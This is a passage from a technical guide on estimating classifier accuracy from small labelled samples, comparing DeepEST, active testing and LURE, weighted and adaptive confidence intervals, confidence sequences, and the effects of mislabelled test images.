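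| Stratified sampling | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Two-stage unequal sampling | 69.5 | 108.9 | 141.5 |
| Unequal sampling | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| Random groups | 70.6 | 106.0 | 142.3 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Sampling that targets errors helps most when the network is accurate. DeepEST found 5.5 times as many errors as random sampling on MNIST but only 1.7 times as many on CIFAR-100, where random sampling already finds many.

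Guerriero and colleagues recommend unequal sampling or random groups as a compromise between precision and the number of errors found. Mixing in 20% to 50% uniform draws is safer because of the outliers.

Leaving out the weights makes the estimate badly wrong. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 ways of selecting test inputs. It reports an average error of 22.7 percentage points for DeepEST's accuracy estimates on classifiers, against 2.0 for random sampling. The paper's figures show that it used the plain share of correct answers. On an MNIST network with 98.68% accuracy, DeepEST found an average of 34.75 errors in 125 labels. This gives a plain accuracy of 72.2%, which is 26.5 points too low and almost exactly the gap the paper reports. With the weights, DeepEST's typical error on an equally accurate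 network in 2021 was about 1.3 points or less.

Selecting inputs with more errors does not necessarily give better training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained each network on its selected inputs, in most cases together with the original training data, and measured the gain in accuracy on the rest of the pool. Selecting the inputs with the highest DSA found the most errors in nearly every classification test but gave the lowest average gain. On MNIST, however, the way they measured the gain puts error-seeking methods at a disadvantage, because these methods remove errors from the images used for scoring and so leave fewer to correct. The last two columns below are calculated from the published gains and error counts.

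| MNIST network | Gain, random | Gain, DSA | Error rate left, random | Error rate left, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 3.94 points | 3.71 points | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| LeNet-4 | 2.60 points | 1.99 points | 0.61% | 0.47% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.96 points | 0.42 points | 0.37% | 0.31% |

Random selection gives the larger gain, but DSA leaves the lower error rate, partly because it removed the hardest images from the scoring set. Only a separate random test set could show which retrained network is better. On LeNet-1, the random selection contained only about seven images the network had misclassified, so most of its gain probably came from the additional training itself.

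Zhang and colleagues found clear harm when they retrained networks that detect Android malware on the selected apps alone. With apps from 2018 and 2019 in the pool, about 96% or more of those selected by DSA were errors, and accuracy on the remaining apps fell by 23 and 28 points. Retraining on randomly selected apps raised accuracy by less than one point. A team should therefore mix the errors it finds with ordinary examples before retraining.

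### Repeat the test after release

A network in use may need testing and retraining more than once. Guerriero and colleagues tried out a cycle for this in the 2023 study that swapped the labels of the digits 2 and 7. An automatic checker first estimates accuracy on each new batch without labels. If the estimate is below 80%, or more than five points below the accuracy measured before release, the team labels a sample chosen by DeepEST and retrains the network on it.

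Each batch had 1,000 images. Each DeepEST sample had 500 labels, and half the draws were uniform. The digits came on three different forms, and the checker used outside knowledge of which digits each form could contain. For example, it counted an error when the network read a 2 on a form meant for 1, 4 and 7.

After the swap in the fourth batch, the checker triggered labelling three times in a row:

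| Batch | True accuracy | Checker's estimate | DeepEST's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.0% | 82.5% | not needed |
| 4 (labels swapped) | 70.0% | 67.8% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 78.1% | 72.5% | 78.4% |
| 7 | 88.8% | 85.0% | not needed |
| 8 | 89.4% | 85.1% | not needed |

When SelfChecker replaced this checker, it did not detect the drop and never triggered labelling, so the cycle depends on a checker that can detect the change. The recovery in the table took 1,500 labels, half of every batch sampled, which would cost the hospital about $18,000. Guerriero and colleagues averaged only five repetitions and did not test whether 1,500 random labels would have worked as well.

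### To compare two networks

Reusing labels to test a second network works well with a random sample, but labels chosen for one network can be a poor sample for another. Suppose network A errs on 1% of the easy inputs and 30% of the hard ones, as before. Network B errs on 4% of the inputs that are easy for A and 3% of those that are hard for A. Both networks make 390 errors and have an accuracy of 96.1%. The table gives the relative efficiency for each network when the tester chooses 200 labels with A in mind.

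| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 1 | 1 |
| Strata, proportional allocation | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Strata, Neyman allocation | 2.05 | 0.78 |
| q ∝ √p | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| q ∝ p | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| DeepEST, r = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The estimates for B are still unbiased if the tester uses the weights. But most of B's errors are on inputs that the sampling rarely selects, so each error in the sample has a large weight. With DeepEST, the tester would need almost five times as many labels as with random sampling to estimate B's accuracy equally well. Unweighted accuracy would be about 75% for A and 97% for B, which would make the comparison misleading.

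Random sampling or proportional strata are the better choice for anyone who expects to test other networks later. A tester who only wants to know which of two networks is more accurate can use far fewer labels by sampling at random from the inputs on which the two networks disagree. When both networks predict the same class, they are either both right or both wrong, so the input cannot affect the difference between their accuracies. The tester can find all the disagreements without any labels.

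Suppose two networks disagree on 600 of 10,000 inputs. The better one is right on 320 of these, the other on 210, and neither on 70. The difference in accuracy is (320 − 210)/10,000, or 1.1 percentage points. With 200 labels drawn from the whole pool, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 1.6 points, too large to tell the networks apart. With 200 labels drawn from the 600 disagreements, it falls to about 0.3 points. But these labels can't give either network's accuracy, because the sample contains no inputs on which the two agree.

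### For the accuracy of each class

Overall accuracy can hide a class that the network often misclassifies. A random sample of 200 images contains about 20 from each class of CIFAR-10 but only about two from each class of CIFAR-100. Labelling an equal number from each class would help, but the tester knows only the predicted classes before labelling.

Dividing the pool by predicted class shows how often each prediction is right. It is harder to measure how many members of a class the network misses, because the missed inputs are scattered among the other predictions. Suppose the hospital's pool of 10,000 images contains 500 malignant ones. The network flags 500 images, 450 of them correctly, so it catches 90% of the malignant images and misses 50. A random sample of 200 includes only about ten malignant images, so an estimate of that 90% has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points.

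Labelling 100 flagged and 100 unflagged images is not enough either. There is a 59% chance that the unflagged sample contains no missed cancer, and the hospital would then conclude that the network catches every cancer. If the sample contains one missed cancer, that image represents 95 unflagged images, and the estimated share of cancers caught drops to about 83%.

The hospital can do better by sorting the unflagged images by the probability the network gave to "malignant". If 40 of the 50 missed cancers are among the top 500 images, labelling 100 of those images would reveal about eight. The hospital still needs to label some of the other 9,000 unflagged images, because they contain the remaining ten missed cancers.

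## Attach an interval and check the run

The hospital tests its network once, so it has to use that one set of labels to judge how far off the estimate may be. The Wilson and exact intervals work for a simple random sample, but not when some inputs were more likely to be drawn than others.

### Intervals for weighted draws

A binomial interval assumes that every label counts equally. In the earlier run with the square-root rule, the 200 labels included one easy error with a weight of 1.448 and 23 hard errors, each with a weight of 0.264. The weighted estimate of accuracy is 96.2%, but a Wilson interval for 24 errors in 200 labels runs from 82.8% to 91.8%, which excludes the true 96.1%. Putting the weighted estimate into the binomial formula does not correct the interval, because the variance is R(1−R)/n only if all the weights are 1.

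For independent draws, the tester can measure the scatter directly. Let xₖ = wₖeₖ be the weighted error of the k-th draw, so that R̂ is the average of the xₖ. Then

s² = Σ (xₖ − R̂)² / (n−1)

estimates the variance per label, and the 95% interval for the error rate is

R̂ ± 1.96 s/√n

In the example run, s² is 0.0172 and the standard error is 0.93 percentage points, close to the true value of 0.99. The interval for accuracy is 94.4% to 98.1%. If the tester has adjusted the estimate with predictions for the whole pool, the same formula applies, with weighted residuals replacing weighted errors.

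For a stratified sample with a fixed number nₕ of inputs from each stratum h, the estimated variance is Σ Wₕ² rₕ(1−rₕ)/(nₕ−1), where rₕ is the share of labelled inputs from stratum h that the network gets wrong. The earlier sample of 132 easy and 68 hard inputs gives a standard error of 0.88 percentage points.

### Intervals for adaptive draws

In DeepEST and active testing, each draw depends on the ones before it, so the contributions are not independent. Thompson's variance formula for the plain average of the step estimates zₖ allows for this. In 2026, Ashouritaklimi and colleagues gave a similar formula for LURE, the weighted average of the same steps, and proved that it leads to a valid interval in large samples:

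σ̂² = (1/n) Σ cₖ² (zₖ − R̂)²

with the interval R̂ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n. The factors cₖ are the ones that turn the step estimates into LURE. For 200 labels from a pool of 10,000, they only range from 0.98 to 1.02.

The proof uses the fact that each zₖ averages to R whatever happened in the earlier draws. A version of the central limit theorem covers sums of this kind, called martingales, so the estimate follows a bell curve once there are enough labels. It needs four conditions:

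- At every draw, each remaining input has a selection probability of at least some fixed fraction of 1/N. Mixing in uniform draws guarantees this.
- The pool grows in proportion to the number of labels and stays larger than it.
- The losses have no extreme tails. A 0-or-1 error always meets this condition.
- The average variance of the steps settles down to a positive constant as labels accumulate.

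Ashouritaklimi and colleagues consider only the last condition a substantial assumption. This condition is hard to prove when a surrogate keeps learning from the labels, and easier when the selection rule is fixed in advance. The theorem also doesn't specify how many labels are enough, and they leave guarantees for small budgets to future work.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues measured coverage over 1,000 trials with 500 labels each, using 90% intervals for the average cross-entropy loss on CIFAR-10. LURE's intervals contained the true value in only 68% of trials. Coverage was 89% to 90% for PPAT, their method that adds a proxy's predictions, and 98% for Zrnic and Candès's active inference. LURE was also less precise than random sampling on CIFAR-10. On a tabular dataset about metabolic pathways, where LURE was much more precise than random sampling, its coverage was 89%. LURE's interval therefore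 seems least reliable when LURE does worse than random sampling, which is when the tester most needs a warning. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues expect LURE's coverage to improve with more labels.

### The bootstrap adds little

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* instead bootstraps the weighted losses, with 1,000 resamples. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that this treats the losses as independent although the sampling made them dependent, so the result isn't guaranteed to be right. The 2025 paper acknowledges this weakness.

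The objection is correct, but it matters little when the labels are a small part of the pool. With many resamples, the bootstrap variance approaches Σ (xₖ − R̂)²/n², which is nearly the formula for independent draws. Because the bootstrap leaves out the finite population correction, its variance is twice the true variance if a tester labels half the pool at random. With 200 labels from 10,000, it is only 2% too high.

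The paper's bootstrap gives 95% intervals for the mean squared error of the estimate. In most settings with at least 100 labels, these intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time, although the paper's introduction gives 88%. Neither figure shows how often an interval for the loss itself would contain the true loss.

### Why the interval can be far too narrow

All these formulas estimate the scatter from the labelled sample. If that sample contains no errors with large weights, the estimate doesn't account for such errors.

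A severe case is the overconfident signal from the reweighting section, which leads the tester to believe that the easy inputs have a 0.1% error rate instead of 1%. With q ∝ p, an easy input has a weight of 30.9 and a hard one 0.103. A typical sample without an easy error contains 58 hard errors, so

R̂ = 58 × 0.103/200 = 3.0%

and the estimated standard error is 0.33 points. The tester reports an accuracy of 97.0%, with an interval from 96.4% to 97.7%. The true accuracy of 96.1% lies outside it, and the true standard error is 3.7 points, 11 times the estimate.

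The next table gives the calculated coverage of the 95% interval for 200 independent draws from the example pool. In the rows marked "wrong", the tester has the same mistaken belief about the easy inputs.

| Selection rule | Signal | Weight of an easy input | Samples with no easy error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not used | 1 | 16% | 95% |
| q ∝ √p | right | 1.4 | 29% | 91% |
| q ∝ √p, 50% uniform | wrong | 1.4 | 29% | 89% |
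| q ∝ √p | wrong | 2.6 | 50% | 71% |
| q ∝ p, 20% uniform | wrong | 4.4 | 67% | 55% |
| q ∝ p | wrong | 30.9 | 94% | 30% |

When an interval from the weighted rules misses the true accuracy, it nearly always lies entirely above it. Mixing 20% uniform draws into q ∝ p reduced the variance to about that of random sampling, but the resulting interval still misses almost half the time. Keeping the weights small therefore matters more to a tester who needs a trustworthy interval than to one who needs only an estimate.

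Stratified sampling has a milder version of the same problem. If the network makes no errors on the 132 easy inputs, which happens in about 26% of samples, that stratum adds nothing to the estimated variance.

### Checks on a single run

The weights of the drawn inputs should average about 1. The variance of one weight equals the average weight over the whole pool, minus 1, so the tester can work out the normal range before labelling anything. For the square-root rule with the right signal, the average weight in 200 draws has a standard error of 0.04, so an average of 0.8 would point to a mistake in the code, such as using 1/(Nq) for draws without replacement or leaving the uniform draws out of q. This check cannot detect a misleading signal, because the weights do not depend on the labels.

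**Effective sample size.** This is

(Σ wₖ)² / Σ wₖ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of random labels that would give the same precision if the signal were unrelated to the errors. For the square-root rule with the right signal, it is about 150 out of 200, although the sample is actually as precise as 386 random labels. A moderate drop is therefore normal when the rule favours likely errors. For q ∝ p with the overconfident signal, the expected value is about 7, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the signal being right. The tester can calculate the expected value in advance as n divided by the average weight over the pool, and change the selection rule before labelling any inputs.

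**Largest single contribution.** With n labels, an error on an input with weight w lowers the estimated accuracy by w/n. With weights capped at 5 and 200 labels, this is up to 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 under random sampling. If one input supplies half of the estimated error rate, the result depends mainly on one label. The tester should check that label and collect more labels, but keep the input, because deleting it would bias the estimate. The tester should also check how large a contribution an error could have made. In the overconfident run above, the largest contribution in the sample is 0.05 points, but one error on an easy input would have added 15 points to the estimated error rate.

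**Labels from the low-risk part of the pool.** The tester should count how many labelled inputs the signal rated as low-risk. The overconfident run has only about six labels from the easy inputs, which make up 90% of the pool. Even if the network gets all six right, its error rate on the easy inputs could still be as high as 39%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. With 124 labelled easy inputs and no errors, the limit would be 2.4%.

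### Keep a random subsample

The tester also benefits from having some labels chosen independently of the signal. Setting aside 50 of 200 labels as a separate random sample raises the variance of the main estimate by a third. The tester can instead make a quarter of the draws uniform, record which ones they were, and use all 200 labels in the weighted estimate. For the example pool with the square-root rule and the right signal, this raises the variance by only 2.4%, equivalent to losing about five labels. A tester who already mixes in uniform draws only has to record which ones they are.

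The uniform draws form a simple random sample, so a Wilson interval is valid for them. With 50 labels the standard error is 2.7 points, so comparing the two estimates reveals only large problems and would usually miss the 0.9-point gap in the overconfident example. Looking for errors among the inputs that the signal rated as safe is more informative. About 45 of the 50 uniform draws are easy inputs. If their error rate were 0.1%, as the tester believes, the chance of finding an error among them would be 4%. At the true rate of 1%, the chance is 36%. One such error is a good reason to distrust the signal, but finding none is only weak evidence that the signal is reliable.

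### Stopping when the result looks good

Labels cost money, so a tester may want to keep labelling only until the interval is narrow enough. The interval then no longer has its stated coverage. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance, and each further look is another chance to miss. If the estimate follows a bell curve and the tester looks at five equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%. With ten looks it is about 19%.

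Stopping at a narrow interval is worse, because the interval is narrowest when the sample has missed the errors. Suppose a tester labels 50 random inputs from the example pool, then continues until the normal interval extends at most one point either side of the estimate. In 14% of runs the first 50 labels contain no errors, so the interval has zero width and the tester stops there and reports 100% accuracy. With the overconfident signal and q ∝ p, most testers would stop early with an estimate near 97%.

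A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after each label, and with at least 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) constructs such sequences for simple random samples from a finite pool. *RiLACS* (2021) applies them to election audits. Auditors can certify the outcome as soon as every value in the interval is consistent with it, and the guarantee still holds if they decide to examine more ballots.

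*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to draws with unequal and adaptive probabilities. The researchers wanted to estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated while checking as few transactions as possible by hand. If every transaction has the same value and is either right or wrong, this is the same problem as estimating accuracy.

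The construction uses imaginary bets. For each candidate error rate m, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that m is wrong. After each label, the wealth becomes

Wₖ = Wₖ₋₁ × (1 + λₖ(zₖ − m))

where zₖ is the step estimate and λₖ is the stake. The gambler chooses the stake before the draw and keeps it small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. If m is the true error rate, zₖ − m averages to zero and the game is fair. A theorem by Ville shows that the wealth in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester therefore rules out every m for which the wealth reaches 20 and keeps the rest as the interval.

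The largest possible weight limits the stakes. Suppose the network makes no errors on 200 labelled inputs. With simple random sampling and the highest allowed stakes, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.5%, the same as the rule of three gives. If an input with a weight of 5 could have come up at any draw, the limit rises to about 7.4%. In the overconfident run with a weight of 30.9, no choice of stakes could raise the lower limit for accuracy above about 51%, whereas the normal interval started at 96.4%. The wide interval reflects the real uncertainty, because the tester has hardly examined the easy inputs.

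A gambler who always bets the maximum loses almost everything at the first large error, so usable strategies involve smaller bets and give wider intervals. Shekhar and colleagues also use predictions as a control variate, which narrows the intervals if the predictions are good and has little effect otherwise.

A simpler option for a tester who wants only a few looks is to raise the confidence level of each interval. With four looks planned in advance, 98.75% intervals keep the total chance of a miss to at most 5%, if each interval has its stated coverage. These are about 27% wider than 95% intervals. With LURE, the tester has to recalculate the weights at each look because they depend on the number of labels.

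### Wrong labels

If an annotator mislabels an image that the network classifies correctly, the image counts as a network error. If the network was confident, the image also has a large weight.

Researchers have measured how common such mistakes are in the three standard test sets. Northcutt and colleagues had people check the labels that an algorithm had flagged. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, combined votes from four vision-language models and earlier label-checking tools. The table compares their counts with the recorded errors of three networks from the 2021 DeepEST study, all out of 10,000 images.

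| Test set | Wrong labels, 2021 | Wrong labels, 2025 | Network's recorded errors | Wrong labels as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 24 | 95 | 16–25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 38 | 641 | 6–8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 552 | 2,952 | 19–20% |

The last column is an upper limit on the number of recorded errors caused by these wrong labels, since a network sometimes agrees with a wrong label. For MNIST, wrong labels may account for up to a quarter of the error rate the tester is trying to estimate.

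The two counts are similar, but they are not independent, because Pang and colleagues used some of the same tools. Of the 54 CIFAR-10 labels counted as wrong, most of Northcutt and colleagues' checkers agreed on the algorithm's alternative for only 18, and no answer won a majority for another 32. Pang and colleagues also counted images for which a second label seemed plausible, and found 469 in MNIST, 1,325 in CIFAR-10 and 6,083 in CIFAR-100. These figures are less reliable, since they depend on a chosen threshold and the models often selected a class even when none of the options fitted.

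Wrong labels shift the average estimate equally under every unbiased method, but they add more scatter when the weights are uneven. Suppose the network is confident and correct on all 54 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, and each has a weight of 5. About one run in five with 200 labels would include one of them, which would lower the estimated accuracy by 2.5 points. These 54 images would add 0.027 to the variance per label, almost half of the total of 0.060 under random sampling for this network. Under random sampling they would add about 0.005.

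The most surprising errors are the best place to look for wrong labels, like the mislabelled film reviews that caused problems for active testing. The hospital could ask a second pathologist to review every recorded error without seeing the network's answer, which would cost about $290 for the 24 errors in the example run. Checking only the errors slightly favours the network, because wrong labels that match its predictions go uncorrected. A second reading of a random subset of the apparently correct answers would show how often that happens.
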